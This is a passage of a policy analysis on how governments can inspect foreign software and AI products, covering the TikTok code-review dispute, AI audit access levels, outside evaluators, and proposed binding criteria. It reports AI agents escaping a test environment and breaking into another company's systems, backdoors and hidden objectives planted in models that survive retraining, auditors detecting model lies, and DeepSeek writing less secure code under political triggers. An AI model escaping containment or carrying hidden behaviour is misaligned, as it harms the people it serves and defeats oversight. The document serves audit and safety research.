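He also argued that reading every line of code would not be enough. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, a practice known as "heating", and users can't tell. The code for heating looks the same whether an employee uses it to promote a singer or a Chinese government message. Outside monitors could see that data had gone to ByteDance, but Newman knew of no way for them to distinguish a legitimate transfer from a harmful one. They also couldn't see what ByteDance discussed with Chinese officials, and Chinese law could forbid the company to reveal it.

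The agreement would therefore have required the government to trust ByteDance, which it did not. Newman cited press reports that ByteDance employees had misused Americans' data. People who knew TikTok's operations had also told investigators that staff shared restricted American data through an internal messaging system with servers in China.

### TikTok's reply

TikTok's expert was Christopher Simkins, who had once represented the Justice Department on the committee that negotiated with TikTok. In a reply to the Department of Justice declaration, he called the comparison with Windows misleading, because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. He wrote that he had organised reviews of systems at least as large, and that a code base's structure matters more than its length.

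The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. Simkins explained that reviewers would use a bill of materials as a guide, scan the code automatically, compare borrowed libraries with the public originals, and read only selected parts themselves. After the first review, they would only have to examine changes. As a further safeguard, Oracle would control the network and could block any unexpected traffic to ByteDance.

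Neither side's estimate involves people reading all the code. Someone who read 400 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need about 3,100 years. Oracle's estimate of three years implies reviewing 1.8 million lines a day, and TikTok's estimate of 180 days implies 11 million. At its estimated pace, Oracle could keep up with the updates as long as ByteDance changed less than about 2.7% of the code a month. The actual rate of change is missing, and it would have helped to settle whether the review was practical.

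A critic quoted in Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center* objected that a few lines of code can introduce a serious flaw, and that reviewers would depend on TikTok to disclose every change. The first objection is hard to answer because automatic scans miss some flaws. The second is weaker because Oracle would build the app and unreviewed code would not run.

Simkins was less convincing about whether outside checks could reveal why a video was promoted. He showed that heating would leave records, which several outside firms would check against written policies. Those checks would catch an employee who broke the policies, but perhaps not one who promoted a plausible video for a hidden reason. He also relied on hashing to protect the phone numbers sent to ByteDance. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer can hash them all quickly, so hashing protects the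 numbers only if ByteDance never gets the secret key used in the calculation.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 without deciding who was right about the code review. It treated the dispute as a national security judgement and deferred to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

### The joint venture that owns TikTok's American business

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. Under a deal that closed in January 2026, a joint venture now owns TikTok's American operations. Markey (2026), a letter to Oracle from a Democratic senator who opposed the 2024 law, describes the venture's safeguards. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, whose staff are to review the source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle stores the data and "assists" with the code review.

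Much of this arrangement resembles the one the government had rejected. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) points out that TikTok and Oracle had already spent several years and billions of dollars on the earlier version. The main difference is that ByteDance now has only a minority stake. But Oracle also owns part of the venture, so it is a less independent inspector than it would have been under the 2022 draft.

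Markey asks whether the reviewers would notice malicious code in an urgent security fix, and whether Oracle's employees read any source code. Oracle had refused to brief his staff. Four months after the deal, the public therefore knew less about the code review in force than about the one the government had rejected, whose terms are in court records.

### Access and assurance levels for AI audits

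AI developers also let outsiders examine their models, on terms that vary. Two papers from January 2026 propose standard levels of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three, and considers what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. At AL1, the lowest level, the evaluator can only send requests and read the replies, and gets minimal information about the model. At AL2 the evaluator gets substantial information and can also see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. At AL3 the evaluator can see all the internal calculations, train the model further, and get comprehensive information about how the developer made and deployed it.

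Time can limit inspectors more than anything else. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and examine the company's practices as a whole. At AAL-3, they take less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

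The table applies both scales to the four criteria. The entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Level | Dependencies | Data flows | Telemetry | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A guess at the base model from its replies | Nothing beyond the first server | Only what an installed app sends | Some changes, from repeated tests |
| AL2 | The developer's account of the training data | The developer's description of the system | As AL1, plus the developer's description | Smaller changes, from word probabilities |
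| AL3 | The model's ancestry, if the evaluator may read the weights | A fuller description, still unchecked | As AL2 | The exact version tested, but not the one customers get |
| AAL-1 | A list of components, largely on trust | A list of recipients, largely on trust | A list of reports, largely on trust | A log of changes, largely on trust |
| AAL-2 | The list, checked against internal records | Recipients, checked against contracts and logs | Reports, checked against server records | The log, checked against approval records |
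| AAL-3 | The build systems as well | Internal tools and staff access as well | The systems that store the reports as well | Everyone who could make a change |
| AAL-4 | No significant hidden component | No significant hidden recipient | No significant hidden report | No significant hidden change |

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which is why the data flow column improves so little from AL1 to AL3. An evaluator who could see every internal value of a model might still not know who keeps the users' letters. A ministry would learn more about data flows from an AAL-2 auditor who could read contracts and server logs but never examined the model.

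Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A new version or a new recipient of data could then suspend a ministry's approval without anyone having to withdraw it.

### How much access, data and computing power

More access costs developers more and puts their secrets at greater risk, so it would help to know how much an audit needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, how much of the audited model they could see and how many queries they got.

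One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. With reasonably large auditing networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This difference in treatment is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so anyone with enough outputs can calculate it.

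In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different query. The auditor's score was the chance of rating a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the auditor scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average, and access to all of the model's internal layers raised it by another 0.11.

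The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and the auditor had to recognise lies. On average, the auditor scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98. But with full access and the most data, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, and for some of those other kinds, more access made the results worse.

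So an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries, but probably not when the developer may be cheating. This matters for hosted models, where an evaluator wants to know whether the host used the approved model. The evidence is still thin, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and the researchers did not vary access to documents or server logs, which matter most for data flows and updates.

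### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, even serious incidents led to only brief outside investigations. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, by the non-profit evaluator METR, which published its report in August. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions, set in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

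Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, both offered more access that autumn. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

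These arrangements could cover the higher rows of the table, because someone inside the company can check a statement against its records. But all four organisations specialise in how models behave or what happens inside them. A ministry would also want people who can trace a build or read a contract with an analytics company.

A finding about a model's behaviour is usually still useful after a few technical details are redacted, but a finding that the developer sends flagged requests to a particular supplier would be much less useful if the developer could remove the supplier's name as confidential. Delays can also mean that a report appears after the version it describes has been replaced. In Britain, by contrast, the Huawei board published its 2019 analysis in full, without a confidential annex, even though a Huawei executive was its deputy chair.

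Bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank has to admit them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

### When the developer refuses

A foreign developer can decline to cooperate unless a law compels it or it wants access to the country's market badly enough. Huawei wanted to sell equipment to British operators, and ByteDance wanted to keep 170 million American users. A Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download has less to lose, because a government can't easily stop people from using copies they already have.

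Evaluators can then use only public weights, installed apps and network traffic. The weights give them more access to the model than many invited evaluators get. They can examine every internal value, train the model further, test whether it was derived from another model and take as long as they like, although they can start only after release. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, they have AL3 access to the model but less than AL1 information about it. They don't know what the training data contained and can't ask the developer.

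The developer's own service is harder to examine because evaluators can't inspect its servers. They can show that a product violates a criterion, as the blogger who examined ZCode did for data flows, but not that it meets one. A fair report would therefore mark the server-side criteria as "not assessed" instead of "failed". A ministry might still reject the product because it can't check it.

### What transfers to AI, and what does not

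Much of an AI product is ordinary code, which inspectors can examine as the centre in Banbury examined Huawei's. They may find the same kinds of neglect. They could also ask to compile the code themselves, as Oracle was to do for TikTok. This code contains most of the dependencies and most of what an evaluator needs to know about telemetry.

Weights present nearly the opposite problem from Huawei's software. Inspectors could read Huawei's source code but could not prove that it matched the product. A hash proves within minutes that a ministry has the weights an evaluator tested, and remote attestation can do something similar for a server, but nobody can read weights the way they can read code. The centre could count 600 calls to unsafe functions and tell Huawei where each one was, whereas an evaluator has no list of known bad values to search for in the weights.

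Access to the inside of a model still helps. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while one that could only send requests did not. But the exercise tested only one planted objective, and the results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a detector can be excellent at finding familiar kinds of lies and poor at finding other kinds.

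The British inspectors' knowledge also stayed useful for longer than an AI evaluator's would. Network equipment stays in use for years, so the inspectors could study the same products repeatedly and tell operators which weaknesses to guard against. An AI model may have a successor within months, and the new model's faults may not resemble the old one's.

Newman's objection about purpose applies almost unchanged to AI. A host may keep flagged requests so its staff can look for misuse. The code that copies these requests would look the same if the staff also passed some to an intelligence agency, so inspectors would have to examine who opened the records and why. That requires access to people and logs as well as code.

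TikTok's recommendation engine is the closest precedent for inspecting a language model because it also uses trained models. The Department of Justice (2024) argued in its main brief that malicious changes to the algorithm would be difficult to detect. Simkins replied that the code review was not necessarily meant to show how the algorithm makes its decisions, only to prevent secret manipulation after Oracle had installed it. The joint venture's answer is to retrain the algorithm on American data. That may work for a system whose choices depend mainly on what its users watch. It would be a weaker safeguard for a language model, since further training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour that Anthropic's researchers planted in 2024. A ministry that fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own letters could not assume that this had removed any unwanted behaviour.

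## Proposals for common criteria and how they could become binding

In 2026 several American authors proposed standards for AI products, most of them with Chinese models in mind. Their proposals cover what the models can do in more detail than what the products contain, send or install. British, European and American officials have also written criteria for AI or for software in general, and some of these come closer to covering dependencies, data flows, updates and telemetry. But few of these proposals and criteria are binding on developers.

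### Proposals that begin with testing

Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy in a State Department office, set out a plan in two publications. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. He also wanted the department to write testing practices for cloud companies that host models from developers they don't trust. The report came out in June through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. In August he explained in Just Security how test results could lead to restrictions:

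1. CAISI tests Chinese models regularly and publishes the results, if possible jointly with allied governments.
2. NIST works with American developers to write testing standards for all models, American or foreign, open-weight or closed.
3. Cloud companies and business customers adopt the standards voluntarily, and federal buyers follow.
4. The Commerce Department uses the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

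The tests would assess how easily someone can jailbreak or hijack a model, whether it contains back doors, and how strongly it reflects a foreign adversary's ideology. Remler expects no current Chinese model to come close to passing.

Remler counts back doors among the things that testers can measure. Testers can sometimes find one, but random tests would probably miss any with a rare trigger, so they could not justify certifying a model as free of back doors. The standards are aimed mainly at cloud companies, coding platforms and makers of business software. These companies could also answer questions about their logs and updates, but everything on Remler's list concerns the model's behaviour.

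His 72-hour deadline is less than half the time CAISI and UK AISI took for their narrow assessment of Kimi K3. It might be enough for a few automated tests of a model, but not for tracing an app's data flows. More staff wouldn't remove every delay. Remler recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds.

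Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) is mainly about who should test AI models. Scale AI is an American company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. Under the framework it proposed in May, the government would name the risks it wants tested, such as help with making pathogens or attacking a power grid. Outside evaluators would build and run the tests, agencies with relevant expertise would interpret the results, and developers would provide early access under formal agreements. The framework has no pass mark, and the government would decide what to do with the findings.

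Scale, itself an outside evaluator, calls such evaluators the "backbone" of this framework. It has developed tests with CAISI since February 2025, and Meta, whose own models would need testing, bought 49% of Scale later that year. Scale may be right that no single agency can employ experts on every risk, but a government that took its advice would need rules about which evaluators may test whose models. The framework also covers only dangerous capabilities, so evaluators would not examine a product's components, who receives its data, its usage reports or its update channel.

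### Proposals that begin with disclosure

In his April essay, Fedasiuk divides the work among several regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could require the disclosures he wants about where users' data goes. The Commerce Department could bar federal contractors, and anyone else who handles sensitive government information, from using models that process data on servers located in, or accessible from, adversary countries. It could also require every model that American cloud companies distribute to achieve minimum scores on standard safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak tests.

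Requiring cloud services to reach a minimum score would partly test the host. An American cloud company could probably get a Chinese model to pass by adding its own filters. That would be good for the company's customers, but the score would provide little evidence of how the same weights behave on somebody else's machine.

For dependencies, Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department treat public model repositories as part of the country's technology supply chain. It could then require them to document where models come from and to scan for known signs of poisoning. NIST could offer a certificate for weights, similar to the safety marks that Underwriters Laboratories gives electrical goods. Nobody now has a clear duty to do any of this. In July 2025, Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, of which there were about 1.5 million. According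 to Fedasiuk, Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security problem.

He acknowledges that the disclosure he proposes will catch companies that were careless about where their data goes, but not those that know where it goes and don't mind. He also accepts that each new requirement may push some developers towards foreign repositories that do no screening.

The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee, which investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, made 12 recommendations in November. Their report groups these under five headings, including "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley, the recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot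 Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. These bans depend on where a model was developed, so a favorable evaluation would not lift them, though it might help an agency get a waiver.

AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had considered making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

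Remler had already argued that labels of this kind mean nothing without published evaluations. The labels would also not show how a company accesses the model. Airbnb, which runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, would carry the same label as a company that sent every request to Alibaba's API. A more useful disclosure would name the model, the host and the countries from which staff can open the records.

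### Criteria that officials have already written

The British code of practice, published in January 2025, is the most complete official text written specifically for AI. Besides its rules on updates, it requires any company that follows it to tell users where and how it will use, access and store their data, including whether employees or partners may review it. If the company builds on a poorly documented model or component, it must be able to justify that choice in writing. But the British government neither checks compliance nor penalises companies for ignoring the code.

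The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary. A European standard gains legal force mainly when the European Commission cites it in support of a law. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding part of that law, which is a strong incentive to follow it, although companies can still comply in other ways.

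The US government has relied on contract terms. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to stop vendors from training public AI models on non-public government data without consent. It also said agencies should require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product under contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, proposed a stricter clause that would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used and supply only American ones.

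GSA revised the draft, but companies still objected. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those worried that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which allows an agency to depart from the standard purchasing rules before completing formal rulemaking. The agency had taken up some of the comments, and contracts could include the clause immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

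The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is binding, though not specific to AI. It applies to hardware and software products, including servers that a product needs to work, and most of its duties are due to take effect in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to process only the data the product needs, supply security updates that users can postpone or switch off, and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the components they include directly. The Act would cover a coding assistant installed on an official's computer, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website, nor weights published without a commercial purpose.

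### How the texts compare

The table sets these proposals and official texts against the four criteria.

| Text | Dependencies | Data flows | Updates | Telemetry | If a product fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remler and Just Security | Tests for back doors in the model | Hijacking tests; possible limits on requests to Chinese APIs | A new assessment for each release | Nothing | Lost customers, later perhaps a Commerce Department ban |
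| Fedasiuk | Documents and scans for models in repositories | Disclosure of where data goes; limits for contractors | Nothing | Only if usage records count as user data | Exclusion from American clouds or sensitive contracts |
| Scale | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The government decides |
| House committees | Origin standard and AI bill of materials | No main recommendation | No main recommendation | No main recommendation | The bans depend on origin, not on a test |
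| British code and ETSI standard | Secure sourcing; reasons for using poorly documented parts | Notice of how the company uses, accesses and stores data | Notice before a model changes; new tests for major updates | Only if usage records count as user data | Nothing |
| US budget office memorandum and GSA's March draft | Disclosure of AI systems used | No training on non-public data without consent | Notice of new AI features | Not treated separately | Breach of contract |
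| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Bill of materials | Only data the product needs | Security updates, with user control | Only data the product needs; users can opt out of activity records kept for security | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from sale |

None of these texts names dependency security, data flows, updates and telemetry together as the criteria for evaluating an AI product. The Cyber Resilience Act has duties that touch on all four, but it applies to products ranging from door locks to operating systems, most of which manufacturers can assess themselves. The British code covers three of the four directly. The G7's minimum elements for an AI bill of materials also come close, but they describe what to record, not how to check it.

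Proposals for common criteria usually omit telemetry. Privacy rules cover it when it identifies a person, and security rules cover it when it exposes a flaw, but sensitive telemetry may do neither. For example, a defence ministry would not want a supplier to have a daily count of how many officers in a military unit use an assistant, even though that count need not identify anyone or involve a flaw.

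A ministry could take most of the common criteria from existing texts. The Cyber Resilience Act supplies the bill of materials, the British code supplies notice of updates, and Fedasiuk's word "accessible" fills a common gap in descriptions of data flows. The ministry would have to write most of the telemetry section itself, along with the rules on evidence, which are vague in nearly all of these texts.

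### From guidance to contract terms

NIST published SP 800-171, its guidance on protecting sensitive government information, in 2015. A Defense Department contract clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the guidance's 110 requirements, but for years afterwards they mostly assessed themselves. The department began adding a certification scheme to contracts in November 2025 and planned to start requiring outside assessors for many contracts a year later. Moving from guidance to routine outside checks therefore took more than a decade.

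A government contract can require the companies that sign it to provide a bill of materials, server logs and notice of updates, to admit inspectors, and to impose the same terms on their suppliers. A contractor that lies about compliance may also face a fraud claim. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, scored itself 104 out of 110 under SP 800-171. An outside consultant later scored it at −142, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

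But contracts bind only companies that want the government's business. If a contractor builds its letter-writing assistant on Alibaba's Qwen, it can make commitments about its own servers and updates, but Alibaba hasn't signed the contract and doesn't have to answer questions about the training data. The contractor can then admit that it doesn't know, find its own evidence or choose another model.

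Congress has begun the same process for AI. The defence policy law for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering and poisoned data, and to put them into its contract rules. The department could reuse its existing assessors, though most of them have been checking passwords and access controls, not where a model's weights came from.

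### Exclusion orders and waivers

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows the government to exclude a supplier without writing a technical standard. A council of agencies reviews the evidence and recommends an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue it for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for theirs.

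The Department of Homeland Security used this Act against DeepSeek in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order, which told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The department dated the order July 24 but did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

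The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. An agency can remove such a product only if it knows what the product is built on, so this part of the order depends on accurate bills of materials or on tests that identify the underlying model. Federal contract rules require contractors to check for new exclusion orders every three months and to report any prohibited product they find. A contractor that had bought a renamed DeepSeek model could follow these rules and still fail to identify the model.

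In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the DHS order and said his No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all models from foreign adversaries. The bill exempts uses such as research and testing.

An exclusion order can stop agencies from using a product but cannot force the developer to disclose anything about it. Technical criteria could be more useful when an agency seeks a waiver. A laboratory that wanted a DeepSeek model for research, for example, might have to show that it had listed the components, fixed the version and blocked outside connections. Without such conditions, granting a waiver means deciding that the agency's need outweighs a risk nobody has measured.

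The government can use the Act against American companies too. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the appeals court relied on a broad reading of the Act when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic. An agency can exclude a supplier without first showing that the supplier's product failed a published test. This makes the power quick to use but gives developers little idea of what they could change to avoid exclusion.

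### What the Commerce Department can compel

The Commerce Department can impose binding rules on private companies as well as government buyers. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit a transaction in information and communications technology if a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied the technology and the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. It can also allow a transaction on conditions, which for an AI service might include a list of components, data storage in the United States or an outside audit. Anyone who violates a prohibition or condition can be fined, and wilful violators can go to prison.

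Remler writes that the department could use this power to name particular developers, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024, or to restrict a whole category, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. He prefers the second approach for AI because test results could determine which models and uses the rule covered. Either kind of rule could stop American firms from hosting a Chinese model or sending requests to a Chinese API.

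The car rule contains two compromises that would matter for AI. The department first proposed that carmakers submit bills of materials, but later had them certify instead that they had checked their supply chains. It also exempted most open-source software. An AI rule with the same exemption might leave out open-weight models, the main subject of the House committees' report, but a rule without it would have to deal with thousands of adapted versions made by people with no connection to China.

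Restrictions on published weights may also face a constitutional or statutory challenge. The department's power comes from an emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Users could make a similar argument about weights that anyone can download, though a court might treat a working model more like a product than a publication. The argument would be much weaker for a paid API.

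Even under a valid rule, the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, as Remler acknowledges, and it can't place inspectors in an office in Beijing unless the developer agrees. The rule also doesn't apply to purely American products. To apply the same four criteria to domestic models, the government would need to use its purchasing power, consumer protection law or a new statute.

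### Costs and capacity

Congress has set aside roughly $10 million a year for CAISI in recent spending laws. Remler estimates in Just Security that $60 million a year, about six times as much, would pay for a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. That is still less than the roughly £66 million a year that Britain gave UK AISI in 2025. His estimate covers the model tests he proposes, so inspections of build systems, contracts and server logs would cost extra.

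The Huawei evaluation centre evaluated about one product a year for each member of staff, which gives a rough idea of the extra resources needed. Suppose that CAISI spent half of the $60 million on computing and that each employee cost $300,000 a year. It could employ 100 people, who would evaluate about 100 products a year at that pace. If every product had a major new version each month, the same staff could keep up with only eight products.

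Better tools would raise that number, and most updates don't need a full evaluation. Even so, a public body could not inspect every AI product agencies use. It would have to inspect only the riskiest ones, license other evaluators, or test widely shared components once and publish the results.

The House committees compare these costs with the cost of acting late. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, enough to cover Remler's testing budget for 83 years. The comparison exaggerates the savings, because replacing a model doesn't involve removing physical equipment. DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. However, models may be harder to find than the Huawei equipment, most of which the government had already located.

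### Objections to binding criteria

Compliance usually costs small companies proportionally more. The Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment under its certification scheme would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. Each assessment would cost about 5% of a year's revenue for a small company with revenue of $2 million, and about 0.006% for a larger one with revenue of $2 billion. Neither estimate includes the cost of meeting the requirements.

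Governments can reduce this burden without dropping the criteria. Under the defence scheme, companies that handle the least sensitive information have to meet only 15 basic requirements and do not need an outside assessor. A ministry could likewise set lighter requirements for a tool that books meeting rooms than for one that reads asylum files. If CAISI tested a particular version of Qwen and published its hash, every contractor that used the file could rely on the results, so a three-person company would not have to repeat the tests.

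Large companies don't always welcome standards either, as the comments on GSA's clause showed. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out the servers, so both have a commercial interest in these models. But their complaint about open-source AI raises a real difficulty. A volunteer project may have good code and careful maintainers but nobody who can sign a contract or pay an assessor. A sensible clause would let the contractor take responsibility for the free components it chose.

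Critics also expect common criteria to become a checklist that companies complete without improving their security. MORSECORP's score shows how badly a checklist can fail when a company assesses itself. Even a checklist completed honestly has limits, as the poisoned LiteLLM releases showed. Criteria that require a demonstration are harder to satisfy on paper alone. For example, a supplier could record its product's network traffic in front of an inspector or show that the customer can refuse an update.

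Remler answers industry complaints about standards by arguing that they would let cloud companies compete on security and would protect them from becoming channels for espionage. That is plausible for a provider whose customers ask about security, but a company that sells cheap access to price-conscious users has less to gain.

Criteria can also go out of date, as happened with an older international scheme called the Common Criteria. Its licensed laboratories test products such as firewalls and smart cards, and some 30 countries recognise at least some of the certificates. Each certificate covers one version of a product in a particular configuration. Windows 2000 received one in October 2002, more than two and a half years after its release. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP.

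Test scores for AI would become outdated even faster. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, so a pass mark based on them would already be too easy for some models. Duties such as naming every recipient of data or giving notice before an update should last much longer, because they don't depend on a particular attack or type of model. Lawmakers could put these duties in the binding text and let NIST revise the tests separately.

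The buyer would then have to adopt the revisions. NIST published a new version of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but earlier that month the Defense Department had issued an exception so that its contractors would keep following the 2020 version.

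## Whether domestic and foreign models should face the same criteria

In his Just Security essay, Remler proposes testing standards under which any model that passed would count as safe, "American or foreign". He also recommends restrictions modelled on two Commerce Department bans, which both targeted companies because of the government they answer to. A Chinese model could pass every test and still fall under such a ban, so a government has to decide whether passing is enough to exempt a model.

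### The case for identical criteria

Supporters of identical criteria argue that the risks lie in measurable properties of the product, that evaluators can test those properties whatever the product's origin, and that equal treatment makes the results credible.

Recent incidents give the first premise some support. Zhipu's ZCode and xAI's Grok Build both uploaded users' whole projects despite settings that seemed to prevent it. A programmer whose passwords were uploaded had much the same problem in either case. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, applies similar reasoning to weights in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, which quotes him as saying that nothing "intrinsic in the weights" will compromise a user. On this view, a company checks Alibaba's Qwen just as it would check Meta's Llama, by confirming that it has the right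 file and being wary of altered copies.

But customers also rely on the company's decisions, which can change. A host that deletes requests after 30 days, for example, could change that policy next week. Inspection can confirm the deletions, but not how long the policy will last or who could order the company to abandon it.

The second premise, that evaluators can test any model, assumes more than it may seem to. Anyone can examine DeepSeek's weights, but outsiders can't examine those of GPT or Claude. Even with full access, evaluators may not find something that a competent person has hidden. For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street had back doors trained into three DeepSeek-V3 models and gave entrants all the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant called zxsimon, lists simple prompting among the approaches that didn't work.

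This weakness gives evaluators a reason to consider origin after all. Suppose that a model has probability *p* of containing a planted back door before anyone tests it, and that testing finds a planted one with probability *d*. If testing finds nothing, the chance that the model has one anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In this invented example, a model has a 1% chance of containing a back door if its developer is under pressure from a hostile government, and a 0.1% chance otherwise. If testing catches only 10% of back doors, a clean result lowers those chances only slightly, to about 0.9% and 0.09%. If it catches 95%, they fall to about 0.05% and 0.005%. Origin therefore matters more when testing is weaker. But nobody knows the true chance for any country, so an evaluator who uses an estimate of it is making a political judgement as well as a technical one.

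Remler argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and that joint testing with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. He also criticizes the opposite imbalance at UK AISI, whose publications covered only American systems until 2026.

Identical rules can still favour one country's companies. China's approval requirement and its "core socialist values" rule cover every generative AI service offered there, but no American frontier model has approval, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Remler's own standard would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which an American model is unlikely to fail. A requirement to name every recipient of users' data would be much harder to write in one country's favour.

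### What researchers found in Chinese models

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that politics can affect the code a model writes. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks and varied details about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as whether it was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or a healthcare provider. Each model received 30,250 requests, covering 121 customer descriptions with five attempts at each task. The researchers ran R1's weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model classified the code as vulnerable or not, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded.

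R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no added context, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

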